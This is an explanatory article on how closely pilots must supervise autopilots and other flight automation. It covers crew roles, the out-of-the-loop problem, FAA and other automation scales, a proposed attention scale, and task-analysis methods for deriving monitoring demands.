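# How much attention a pilot must give an aircraft that flies itself, and how that requirement changes during flight

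## The pilot as supervisor of automation

In aviation, supervisory control is the work a pilot does while automation flies the aircraft. The pilot sets targets, watches how the aircraft follows them, and steps in when something goes wrong. This work fills most of a modern flight. Amy Pritchett, then head of aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University, said pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. The Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), a US transport department write-up of her talk, gives no measurements behind the figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. In her account, pilots spend the rest of the flight managing, which means looking outside, talking to air traffic control and their airline, and staying ready to take over.

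Supervising the automation takes more attention close to the ground, where looking away for a few seconds can matter, than in calm cruise, where it usually doesn't.

### What the automation does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold a target the pilot has chosen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the parts in *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009) for general aviation (mostly private and light aircraft). To head due west, for example, the pilot turns a knob to 270 degrees and engages heading mode. A computer called the flight director uses the present heading and bank angle to calculate which way to turn and how steeply to bank, usually 30 degrees or less. Small motors called servos then move the controls. Many larger aircraft also have an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power in a similar way.

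The pilots enter the route into the flight management system (FMS) as a series of waypoints. The FMS computes the course to the next waypoint and, when the aircraft reaches it, moves on to the one after. The autopilot steers along this route when navigation mode is engaged.

Each autopilot mode controls only part of the flight, which can surprise a pilot who is supervising it. In heading mode, the aircraft keeps holding the selected heading even where the programmed route turns. The ordinary navigation mode steers left and right but does not control altitude. In vertical-speed mode, an autopilot working as designed will stall the aircraft if the pilot selects a faster climb than the engines can sustain. The pilot therefore has to know which mode is active. The flight mode annunciator displays this, and the FAA wants pilots to check it after every change.

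### Two pilots, one pilot, a remote pilot

Airline crews divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The FAA's 2022 advice to airlines, *Flightpath Management*, makes the pilot flying responsible for managing the aircraft's path and energy (its speed, height and thrust) and both pilots responsible for monitoring them. These responsibilities stay the same when the autopilot is on, and the pilot flying should still hand over the role before starting anything distracting. To make the exchange, one pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they briefly review the state of the aircraft.

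The pilot monitoring calls out deviations and expects the pilot flying to correct them. On an approach, the call might be "one dot high", meaning the aircraft is above the proper descent path. In the FAA's example, if two calls in a row get no response, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes over and abandons the landing. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, traces the change of emphasis to a 2003 circular in which the FAA reasoned that a title should describe what pilots are doing.

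An airliner therefore has two layers of supervision. The pilot flying supervises the autopilot, and the pilot monitoring supervises both. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed removing one layer during cruise by letting one pilot sleep while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations and commissioned a study of it.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, list the manufacturers' conditions for letting one pilot fly while the other rests: the automatic flight control system is engaged, no failure has occurred that would require ending the arrangement, and the crew expects no problems with weather or airspace. The resting pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit, but for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes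 to recover from grogginess. In a simulator experiment, crews had to end the rest early and reported difficulty working as a crew again, partly because one pilot had just woken and partly because that pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The researchers had given them no set procedure for the briefing, which may explain some of the difficulty.

EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that a lone supervisor in a current cockpit would be as safe as a two-pilot crew. Its main concerns were pilot incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks and physiological needs. The conclusion does not establish how much riskier a lone supervisor would be.

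A remote pilot supervises the aircraft through a data link, which adds delay and can drop out. Onboard systems therefore have to make the quick corrections that keep the aircraft level, while the pilot sets routes and altitudes and instructs the aircraft to return. The pilot cannot feel a vibration or hear a change in the engine's sound unless a sensor detects it and the link transmits it.

More capable automation also leaves the pilot less involved in flying the aircraft. Such automation is usually called "autonomy", which here means automation that also chooses among actions without a separate instruction for each, as when an aircraft selects its own diversion airport. Pritchett worried that pilots get less and less practice at the task they supervise but still have to recognise when to step in.

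### Attention, vigilance, workload and situation awareness

In 1992, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, gave a strict definition of supervisory control as an arrangement in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The turn to 270 degrees fits this definition well. The pilot sets the heading once with the knob, then watches it change while the computer makes all the small corrections.

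Attention means selecting some information to think about at the expense of the rest. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement whenever an aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, which is also when radio frequency changes and new altitude clearances are likely. The announcement took one pilot's attention away from the flight when both pilots needed to focus on it, and the airline dropped the rule.

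Vigilance means watching over a long period for something that seldom happens. Many autopilots, for example, have an indicator that shows how far the automatic trim, which keeps the aircraft in balance, has moved. The indicator almost never reaches the end of its range in normal flight. If it stays near the end, there may be ice on the aircraft, or a trim servo may have failed. A pilot could check the indicator for years without seeing anything unusual.

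Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up. Equipment meant to help can increase it. A pilot who programs the flight director and then follows its cues by hand is doing two jobs at once, and the FAA warns that this greatly increases workload. Letting the autopilot follow the cues reduces it.

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In another of the FAA's examples, a pilot has just changed the FMS and expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft starts rolling left, the power increases and the nose comes up. The pilot has to notice the roll, understand that it contradicts the plan, and foresee that the aircraft will soon be off its path and altitude. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back by hand. Without expecting a right turn, the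 pilot might not have recognized that anything was wrong.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A supervisor who loses track of what the automation is doing is "out of the loop" and slow to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants such as chemical works but includes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

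Taking over from automation requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Hand skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who and has only monitored for long enough will control the process like an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed. Bainbridge concludes that the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but that automation tends to leave them with less skill and a heavier workload.

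Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She also foresaw a problem that would take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would lack.

Then there is the picture of the moment. Someone in active control carries around a set of predictions and half-made decisions about the process, and these take time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant. A monitor who has to act at once acts on very little. (Experiments on delayed takeover have since measured how long pilots take.)

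Monitoring automation is also difficult. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Also, if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

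Good automation can also hide a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow failure holds everything steady until it can correct no further, and by then the failure may be too advanced to control. For example, as ice builds up on an aircraft, the autopilot trims against it and keeps the aircraft level. The altitude and heading displays look normal, and the only early sign may be on the trim indicator, which rarely shows anything unusual.

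It is unclear how much of this carries over to aircraft, because Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's experiments, and a pilot in cruise, with radio calls to answer and fuel to check, is not quite like a subject in a vigilance study. Some of the findings she reports favour automation. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better when there was a single loop to manage, but that control was better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Handing over the flying therefore does not always make the pilot less mentally engaged, and the effect depends on what the pilot does with the spare capacity.

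The core of Bainbridge's argument still holds up. Decades later, in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch stresses that removing people from the operation of a system does not remove the potential for human error, since people remain part of any such system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds differently, arguing that human factors specialists too often treat the variability of human performance as a liability, when few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had come close to this point when she observed that written procedures cannot cover every case, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

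ACT ARC cites the accidents of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as the leading examples of inadequate monitoring. In each, the crew failed to observe and respond to a critical event affecting the flight path. The committee also blames the airlines' monitoring procedures and training, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from automation itself.

### Required and actual attention

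The supervising pilot is the person responsible for the flight, whether on board or on the ground. Required attention is how much attention this pilot must give to catch a fault and correct it in time. It depends on what can fail in the task, how fast, and how easy the failure is to notice. Actual attention is how much the pilot is giving, which researchers can only estimate, using gaze, responses or physiological signals.

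A pilot can pay close attention and still miss what needs watching. For example, a pilot climbing in vertical-speed mode near the limit of the engines' power might stare at the heading, which hardly needs a glance in calm air, while the airspeed falls on the next instrument. Even looking at the right instrument may not be enough. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a log so that they will pay attention, and remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

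Rules tend to state the requirement without qualification. In its certification policy ANM-99-01, the FAA repeats earlier guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and its autopilot "at all times". Its later training advice distinguishes between phases of flight. It recommends that crews learn which phases leave them most vulnerable and with little time to correct a deviation, then arrange their other work around those phases. It also recommends "mentally flying" the aircraft while the autopilot is on, which seems sensible for a descent. But if Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention is even roughly right, few pilots will manage this across an ocean, and their monitoring will fall short of any rule that requires it.

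Setting a more realistic requirement raises three questions. The first is how to grade it. A scale invented here for illustration might run from hands-on control through continuous watching, periodic checking and being on call to no supervision; the FAA has its own automation categories. The second is how to base the grade on what the pilot must see and decide, and how soon, rather than on a designer's confidence in the product. Bainbridge had already sorted failures by the time they allow, arguing that those that do harm within seconds need an automatic response, and that a person has time to work out what is happening only if the process can wait several minutes. The third question is how to move safely from one grade to another, since a pilot who has been on call for two hours, perhaps asleep, will not be watching properly the moment an alarm sounds.

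## Schemes that grade how closely automation must be watched

Engineers and regulators have written many scales of automation, and most grade what the machine can do. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) compares examples from several fields. One for surgery runs from level 0, where humans perform every task, to level 5, where a robot can carry out the entire operation. One for factories also has six levels and ends with little or no human oversight. Aviation has several scales but no agreed vocabulary. The Law Commission (2025) notes that "highly automated" aviation has no legal definition in the UK.

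A scale can grade what a machine can do, how much authority it has to decide and act, or how much attention a person must give it. These tend to change together, but the attention required can change while the other two stay the same. An autopilot holding a course has the same abilities and authority at 500 feet above the ground as at 35,000 feet, but the pilot must watch it far more closely at 500 feet.

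No published aviation scheme appears to grade the pilot's attention directly. The closest schemes are one from the FAA for air taxis, which separates active from passive monitoring, and one for uncrewed boats. The five-level working scale sketched earlier borrows from both.

### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) divides automation into four categories: assistive, supervised, alternative and autonomous. The categories apply to individual tasks, never to a whole aircraft, so an aircraft's autopilot, autothrottle and automatic fuel system might each be classified separately. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. Designers may also have to break up a large task such as navigation before classifying it.

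Three yes-or-no tests separate the categories.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

A flight director would be assistive when the pilot follows its cues by hand, because the pilot still does the flying. If the autopilot follows the same cues while the pilot watches, steering becomes a supervised task.

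Alternative automation can work unwatched, but only in some conditions. For example, if a system could keep an aircraft clear of other traffic only in good visibility, the pilot could leave it alone in clear air but would have to take the task back before entering cloud. Autonomous automation must meet a stricter standard because the pilot has no means of doing the task. It must reliably identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition.

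The monitoring test has only two answers, so "supervised" covers systems that need very different amounts of attention. An autothrottle on final approach and an automatic fuel system in cruise are both supervised if the pilot must monitor them. The autothrottle needs almost constant watching, because if it lets the speed decay near the ground, the pilot may have only seconds to notice and add power. A slow fuel imbalance could build for many minutes before it mattered, so the fuel system needs only an occasional look at the gauges.

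The FAA wants the categories to group requirements for how reliable a system must be and what qualifications its pilot needs. A yes-or-no test suits that purpose well enough, since automation that nobody monitors has to be more reliable than automation with a pilot ready to correct it. The categories are not detailed enough to plan a pilot's attention, and the FAA did not design them to tell pilots where to look.

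### Scales of capability and authority

Other aviation scales mostly grade the machine. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists one with six levels: no automation, assistance, partial automation, highly automated, fully automated and autonomous. Someone using this scale has to infer the pilot's job from the machine's grade, which can leave much of that job unspecified. *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) matches human roles to six levels of automation for electric air taxis. At the highest level, where a swarm of aircraft flies itself, human involvement is "minimal or limited to strategic oversight". This description doesn't specify whether a supervisor could safely look away for a minute or an hour.

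The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, with Thomas Sheridan, proposed a ten-level scale in 2000 that grades authority instead. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces it. The choice of a diversion airport shows how it works:

- At level 1, the pilot chooses without help.
- At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a complete set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion.
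- At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the pilot approves.
- At level 6, it allows the pilot a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.
- At level 7, it acts and then always informs the pilot.
- At levels 8 and 9, it informs the pilot only if asked, then only if it decides to.
- At level 10, it decides and acts without involving the pilot at all.

Giving the computer more authority does not always reduce the attention it needs from the pilot. At level 5, nothing happens without the pilot's approval, so a busy pilot causes only a delay. At level 6, a busy pilot can miss the chance to veto, and the aircraft then turns towards an airport that may be unsuitable. The pilot's attention is therefore more urgent at level 6, at least until the time to veto runs out. Moving from level 7 to level 8 also adds a demand, because the pilot can no longer wait to be told about a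 decision and has to remember to ask.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The ten levels describe the third function. A system can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a flight director calculates a turn but leaves the pilot to fly it. The division helps identify what a supervisor must watch. If automation carries out the action, the pilot can watch the aircraft's response. If it also gathers the information, the pilot may need a second source to check it.

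Gawron mentions a simpler scale that some aircraft operators use. It has three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot with short-term guidance from the crew, and using the autopilot with the flight management computer for hours at a time. This scale takes time into account, which the ten-level scale does only for the veto. However, it measures how long an instruction lasts, and a pilot who has entered a six-hour route can't necessarily ignore the aircraft for six hours.

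EASA's levels for artificial intelligence also depend mainly on authority. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) lists five: human augmentation, human assistance, human-AI collaboration, more autonomous AI and fully autonomous AI. At the third level, a person oversees the system and can override it. At the fourth, the person can still override it, but the description no longer includes oversight. At the fifth, the person cannot override it at all. The loss of oversight between the third and fourth levels is the only change in attention that the scale marks clearly. EASA may have revised the levels since 2023. Pilot-authorised task contracts, in which the pilot agrees beforehand what the automation may do on its own, also grade authority.

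Some scales that grade a machine's autonomy also cover human attention, but they tie it to the machine's level. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), a level 3 system can act on its own plans for dealing with faults but needs human approval for mission-level plans. A level 4 system carries out mission-level plans and reports the results, and people monitor it "on a regular schedule". Because the scale doesn't grade attention separately, it can't describe a level 4 spacecraft that needs close watching during one risky manoeuvre.

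### Schemes that grade the supervisor

The FAA's concept for urban air mobility (air taxis and similar services) sorts human roles into three categories by the person's place in a control loop. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) describes and criticises these categories. A human within the loop is always in direct control. A human on the loop supervises, actively monitors the systems and can take full control when necessary or desired. A human over the loop monitors passively and acts when the automation prompts them to.

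Kaliardos, who works at the FAA, asks where active monitoring ends and passive monitoring begins, which the definitions don't make clear. They also leave open whether a person over the loop may intervene without a prompt from the automation, and which category alerts belong in, since all three could include them. He points out that pilots today already use automation to control the flight path and take more direct control when they need to. An ordinary flight could therefore fit more than one category, and two people could disagree about which one applied at a given moment.

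The boat scheme has firmer definitions. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* comes from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, which is unrelated to the airline training committee ACT ARC. It describes three levels of supervision:

- In attended operation, vigilant watchstanders supervise the vessel continuously and are ready to act.
- In monitored operation, an operator can focus on other tasks but checks the vessel at regular intervals, relying partly on alarms. The operator must be able to take over remotely and may need to reach the vessel.
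- In independent operation, the operator reviews the vessel's status periodically and relies largely on alarms. The vessel may be too far away for anyone to reach it in time.

The most useful feature of this scheme is that it grades supervision separately from autonomy. A remotely steered boat is always attended, but a boat with any higher level of autonomy may be attended or unattended. The operator chooses the level of supervision based on the vessel, its environment and the tolerable risk. The choice also depends on the communication link, because nobody can attend a vessel that does not send data constantly.

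One of ACT's examples is a 20-foot boat surveying the seabed ten nautical miles from shore, in light traffic and fairly calm water. The boat can follow a list of objectives by itself and display some of its readings, but it can't set off alarms. Under the definitions, it would be a poor candidate for independent operation even in calm water, because an operator who looked away would get no warning of a fault.

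These levels are harder to apply to aircraft. A boat that loses power in open water will often drift, which may give the operator time to work out what to do, whereas an aeroplane that loses power starts to descend. ACT also gives no figure for "regular intervals", so it doesn't specify how long the supervisor may look away.

People sometimes describe levels of driving automation by what the driver may do. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* says that a driver at level 3 can watch a film but must intervene if the car gives notice. Level 4 is "mind-off", and the driver can fall asleep, though only in limited areas or circumstances. These descriptions are easy to understand and close to a scale of attention. The official levels are more complicated because they combine several driving functions. At level 1, for example, automation controls speed or steering, and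 at level 2 it controls both. Kaliardos calculates that even a coarse breakdown of the driving task has 24 functional states, which the standard reduces to six levels.

*Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, by Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, proposes three operator roles for air taxis. A pilot in command controls one aircraft. A system operator manages perhaps 10 to 15, assigning their flight paths but unable to fly any of them directly. A system assistant sets broad goals, such as a list of deliveries, and helps when a system fails or a passenger has an emergency. The researchers give no number of aircraft for this role.

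These roles are graded by the person's authority and the number of aircraft. The researchers address attention through the problems they expect with each role. They think a pilot controlling one aircraft is less likely to fall out of the loop, that managing many aircraft could raise workload, and that an assistant may become complacent or lose vigilance. Watching is useful only if the person can act on what they see. A manager who notices an aircraft rolling the wrong way, for example, can assign it a new path but can't level the wings, so the automation has to handle any fault that needs a quicker correction.

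### A working scale of attention

A scale of required attention needs criteria that lead different people to give the same task the same grade. The working scale uses four criteria: what the pilot must watch, how often, how fast the pilot must respond, and which other tasks the pilot may do.

A pilot must check a task at least once per look-away interval, which is the longest time the task can safely go unwatched. If a fault occurs, the pilot must correct it within the response window, which is the time from the start of the fault until it is too late to prevent harm. The look-away interval must be shorter than the response window because the pilot needs time to understand and correct a fault after noticing it.

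| Attention level | What the pilot watches | How often | How fast the pilot must respond | Other tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on control | How the aircraft responds to the pilot's own inputs | All the time | At once | Very short ones, such as a radio call |
| Continuous watching | The automation's active mode and the aircraft's path | With gaps of a few seconds at most | Within seconds | Those that keep the pilot's eyes on the flight |
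| Periodic checking | Selected readings, such as fuel | At intervals no longer than the look-away interval | Within minutes | Planning, paperwork or checking other systems |
| On call | Nothing until an alert | Only when alerted | Within a time stated in advance | Any the pilot can drop in that time |
| No supervision | Nothing | Never | No response needed | Any |

The entries are illustrations. No standard sets them, and a real scale would need figures for each task and aircraft.

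An attention level applies to a task in particular conditions. Controlling altitude with the autopilot might need only periodic checking in calm cruise but continuous watching in a descent towards mountains, even with the same equipment. Different tasks can also need different levels of attention at the same time. The pilot might check the route and fuel periodically while remaining on call for a loss of cabin pressure.

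The cabin pressure example shows why the four answers are worth keeping along with the name of the level. The pilot does not need to watch the pressure gauge, because a warning will sound, but must then put on an oxygen mask within seconds. The task is "on call", but the response time is too short for the pilot to nap at the back of the aircraft. A pilot on call to approve a new route in ten minutes is at the same level but has much more freedom. Kaliardos's main objection to categories is that they leave out details like this, and keeping the answers beside the label preserves at least some of them.

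Averaging the levels for separate tasks also doesn't give the right level for the whole flight. Suppose five tasks each need a ten-second check every minute. Each one counts as periodic checking, but together they take 50 seconds of every minute, leaving the pilot almost no time for anything else. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can also become a significant risk, because the pilot must predict how the systems will behave early enough to intervene.

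Some of the FAA's categories span more than one level of the working scale. Assistive automation usually falls under hands-on control, since the pilot is still doing the task. Supervised automation can require either continuous watching or periodic checking. With alternative automation, the pilot must be on call if the system might reach its limits with little notice. If those limits are predictable and far off, as with a system that works everywhere except over one stretch of the route, the task needs no supervision until the aircraft gets near them. Autonomous automation needs no supervision for its task, although the pilot still has to manage the rest of the flight.

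### Whether autonomy has levels

Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, objects to any levels of autonomy. In his view, a system performs a task either autonomously or under supervision, with no partial state. A person is supervising if they watch and are able and willing to act, even if they never need to. If they watch but cannot act, they are only observing, and the system is autonomous. The system is also autonomous if they could act but don't watch.

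Newman therefore argues that a developer builds automation and a user grants it autonomy by trusting it enough to stop supervising, so autonomy is not a feature of the device. The same drone might fly a simple route unsupervised in good weather but need supervision for a complex task or in a storm. He sees partial autonomy as a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks.

Newman accepts levels of automation, so his argument does not rule out a scale of attention, which grades supervision rather than autonomy. His own test is hard to apply without degrees of supervision. For example, a pilot who checks the fuel every ten minutes, and would act if something were wrong, isn't watching it most of the time. Either the task is supervised throughout, in which case supervision can be more or less frequent, or it switches between supervised and autonomous with every glance, which seems a strange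 way to describe a routine fuel check.

Strict binary definitions can also conflict over which tasks are autonomous. If a pilot could do a task but safely leaves it to automation without watching, Newman would call the operation autonomous. The FAA would call the automation "alternative", because it reserves "autonomous" for tasks the pilot has no means of performing.

Newman is right that levels belong to tasks and circumstances rather than aircraft, but the weak point in his account is trust. A user who trusts an autopilot and stops watching it hasn't changed how much attention it requires, so the task still needs watching if that trust is mistaken.

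### Whether monitoring is a job worth grading

Amy Pritchett raised a more basic objection at an aerospace conference in 2026, saying that the usual arrangement, in which automation acts and a human watches, gives people a job they do badly. She cited a 1951 National Research Council report on the limits of human monitoring, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She also said that most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for trouble and then intervene in time.

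Disagreement about who is responsible makes this worse. Under FAA rules, as Pritchett describes them, a pilot in command can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains responsible for the flight however little of the flying is left to do. Sato and colleagues place responsibility for safe operation with the automation when the human is only an assistant, which those rules would not allow for a pilot in command.

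A scale of attention might therefore make a bad job look acceptable by giving it a tidy label. Pritchett made a similar complaint about her own field in 2017, when, according to the Volpe Center, she said that researchers accept the overall architecture and then quibble over the interface, training and procedures. Her complaint could also apply to grading how closely a pilot must watch.

Grades can provide evidence for Bainbridge's case. If a proposed aircraft needs four hours of continuous watching from one pilot, with no other tasks allowed, and her half-hour limit on effective watching is roughly right, the designer learns from the grade that the job is unreasonable and should be changed. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a survey of the same problem in cars, similarly lists six solutions, of which the first is to avoid the supervisory role altogether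 and the second is to reduce it.

Levels also help to describe what Pritchett's remedies would achieve. Brinkmann, in what appears to be another account of the same talk, reports that Pritchett wants automation to tune the radios, run regular system checks and tell the pilot if something is going wrong. On the working scale, this would move the system checks from "periodic checking" to "on call". But adding an alert and relabeling the task does not make it safer if the alert misses the failures that matter.

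The reply answers only part of the objection, because anyone using a scale that runs from hands-on control down to no supervision may start to treat each step down as progress. Pritchett wants pilots to do more flying to stay skilled and engaged, which means deliberately choosing a more demanding level on this scale. She notes that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Pilots might be least prepared for these malfunctions at the level where they have the least to do.

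Pritchett wants people to judge automation as a member of a team, while the FAA's framework advises against words such as "teaming" because they can give pilots a false idea of what a system can do. A specification could include the functions she asks for, such as announcing what the system is doing and requesting help near its limits, without using the word "teaming".

### What a classification can and cannot establish

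Going through a flight task by task can show whether a classification has a place for every task and whether any task fits two levels equally well. Several people could also grade the same tasks separately to test whether the classification gives consistent results. If they disagreed about whether a pilot was monitoring actively or passively, the definitions would need more work. Airline experience suggests that defining workable levels can be difficult. Kaliardos cites a study of flight path management which found that some airlines had tried to use levels of automation, but many had to revise their policies to reflect how pilots used the equipment.

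He also points out that engineers approving an aircraft don't rely on automation categories. They may have to examine hundreds of functions and how they interact, and a category leaves out details they need. An attention level also leaves out details, so it can summarise an analysis of a task but can't replace it.

Putting a job on a scale does not show that people can do it. The estimate of 10 to 15 aircraft per manager comes from existing tasks that resemble future air-taxi work. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers who proposed the three roles, also worked on trials at NASA's Langley Research Center. Aerospace America reports that the team flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, and then simulated supervision of several aircraft. Operators consistently said they would not be able to monitor several at once and would need automation to do more of the routine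 work. This does not disprove the estimate, because it was their opinion of a simulation and because monitoring several aircraft closely is different from assigning paths to them. But it is a good reason not to treat the number in a role description as a measure of human capacity. The FAA still lists, among the challenges ahead, developing criteria to assess whether pilots can monitor automated systems and intervene when needed.

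## Deriving attention demands from an analysis of pilot work

The level of attention a pilot must give can be based on a task analysis, which systematically breaks down a job into goals, tasks, information needs and decisions. Hierarchical task analysis can be used to describe what pilots do and in what order, cognitive task analysis to identify the cues pilots use to make decisions, and goal-directed task analysis to list what they need to know.

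### Breaking a flight into tasks

In a hierarchical task analysis, the analyst starts with a goal, such as landing at the planned airport, and divides it into subtasks, such as slowing down, following the approach path and getting a landing clearance. The analyst keeps dividing these until they are small enough to time or assign to one person. At each level, the analyst writes a plan that gives the order of the subtasks and the conditions for starting them. The plan for an approach might be to extend the landing gear, then follow the path down to 200 feet, checking the airspeed throughout, and go around if the runway isn't visible by then.

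The plan matters for attention because it shows which tasks overlap. A list of tasks would include the airspeed check, but it wouldn't show that the pilot must keep repeating it while doing everything else. Analysts usually work from manuals, checklists, interviews and observation, and they produce a tree of tasks with their order and timing.

*Going SPO* (SPO stands for single-pilot operations) applies the method to a Boeing 777 flown by two pilots on approach to a domestic airport. The analysts sorted the work of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring into action, monitoring and communication tasks, and a series of experts checked the result. Listing monitoring separately is useful because a list of control movements would miss the checks in which a pilot reads a gauge, finds nothing wrong and touches nothing.

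Schutte (2017), in *Task Analysis of Two Crew Operations in the Flight Deck*, examined timing in more detail. He compiled a task list from published work and operations materials, then set the tasks against the schedule of an actual flight. He marked each task as discrete or continuous, as heads up or heads down, and by whether the pilot can do it alongside other tasks. He also marked redundant tasks. Removing a check that one pilot repeats after the other saves work, but it also removes a chance to catch a mistake. At the German Aerospace Center, Ebrecht (2023) did a similar analysis as a baseline for the automation that a single pilot of a large aeroplane would need.

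### Finding the cues behind decisions

Cognitive task analysis usually begins with an experienced pilot's account of a difficult flight. The analyst puts the events in order, then asks what the pilot noticed at each point, what the pilot expected to happen next, and what would have led to a different choice. Analysts may also watch pilots at work. They can link each important decision to the cues and expectations it depends on by comparing many accounts.

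*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) draws on four studies of US Army helicopter operations to list 25 cognitive requirements for pilots of future aircraft. One is managing automation and supervising autonomy, which the researchers link to making sense of the situation, directing attention, managing workload and coordinating with others. Supervising an aircraft that flies itself therefore involves more than looking at the right display.

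One of their cases concerns two Apache attack helicopters supporting troops in a mountain village. While planning the mission, the four pilots noticed an overhang above the village that would give an enemy a strong position. They planned an orbit that made full use of the aircraft's automatic hold modes. Once airborne, the team leader saw the troops moving up towards the overhang and realised he could not keep his sensors on it from the planned orbit. He worked out a series of turns through a narrow band of airspace, which the pilots had to fly by hand. This increased his workload but made it easier for his co-pilot to keep the target in view.

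The automation had not failed, and no alarm would have sounded. The cue was outside the aircraft, and the leader understood it only because he had studied the village beforehand. An analyst who considered only equipment faults might have graded the orbit as needing periodic checking and missed the reason the pilot had to take over.

A memorable incident may not be typical, and people remember their reasoning imperfectly. Written reports offer a larger sample. Irwin and Kelly (2020) coded 223 narratives from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American flight crews voluntarily report safety problems, and identified what pilots pay attention to inside and outside the aircraft. But researchers can't ask the pilots who wrote the reports follow-up questions, such as what else was on the display.

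### Listing what the pilot needs to know

Goal-directed task analysis is a form of cognitive task analysis that focuses on situation awareness (SA). Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes how the analyst identifies the goals an operator must achieve, the decisions each goal involves, and the information needed for each decision. In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998) used this method with experienced airline pilots to derive the main information requirements for visual and instrument flight.

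Suppose the goal is to arrive with enough fuel in reserve. The pilot has to decide whether to continue or divert, which requires knowing the fuel remaining, the rate of use, the wind, and the distance to each possible airport. The analyst then sorts these needs by the three parts of situation awareness. The pilot must perceive how much fuel is left, understand whether that is less than planned, and predict how much will remain on landing. A fuel gauge shows only how much is left. If the automation also calculates the fuel remaining on landing, the pilot no longer has to do the arithmetic but must judge whether the answer is plausible.

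A list of the information a pilot needs should remain valid when equipment changes more often than a list of the pilot's actions. A pilot will still need to know the fuel on landing after a designer removes the switches. But the list doesn't show how often the pilot needs each item. "Fuel remaining" appears on it whether the pilot needs it every second or every half hour. The list may also come from a small sample. *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) drew on eight ship pilots, so its list may depend on what a few of them happened to mention.

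### Adding up simultaneous tasks

A pilot may be able to do each of several tasks separately but not all of them together. In the 1980s, researchers at Anacapa Sciences, a US Army contractor, developed a method for finding the moments when the combined tasks are too much for the pilot. They defined workload as the total demand on the operator's attention, so their workload ratings are directly relevant to how much a pilot can supervise at once.

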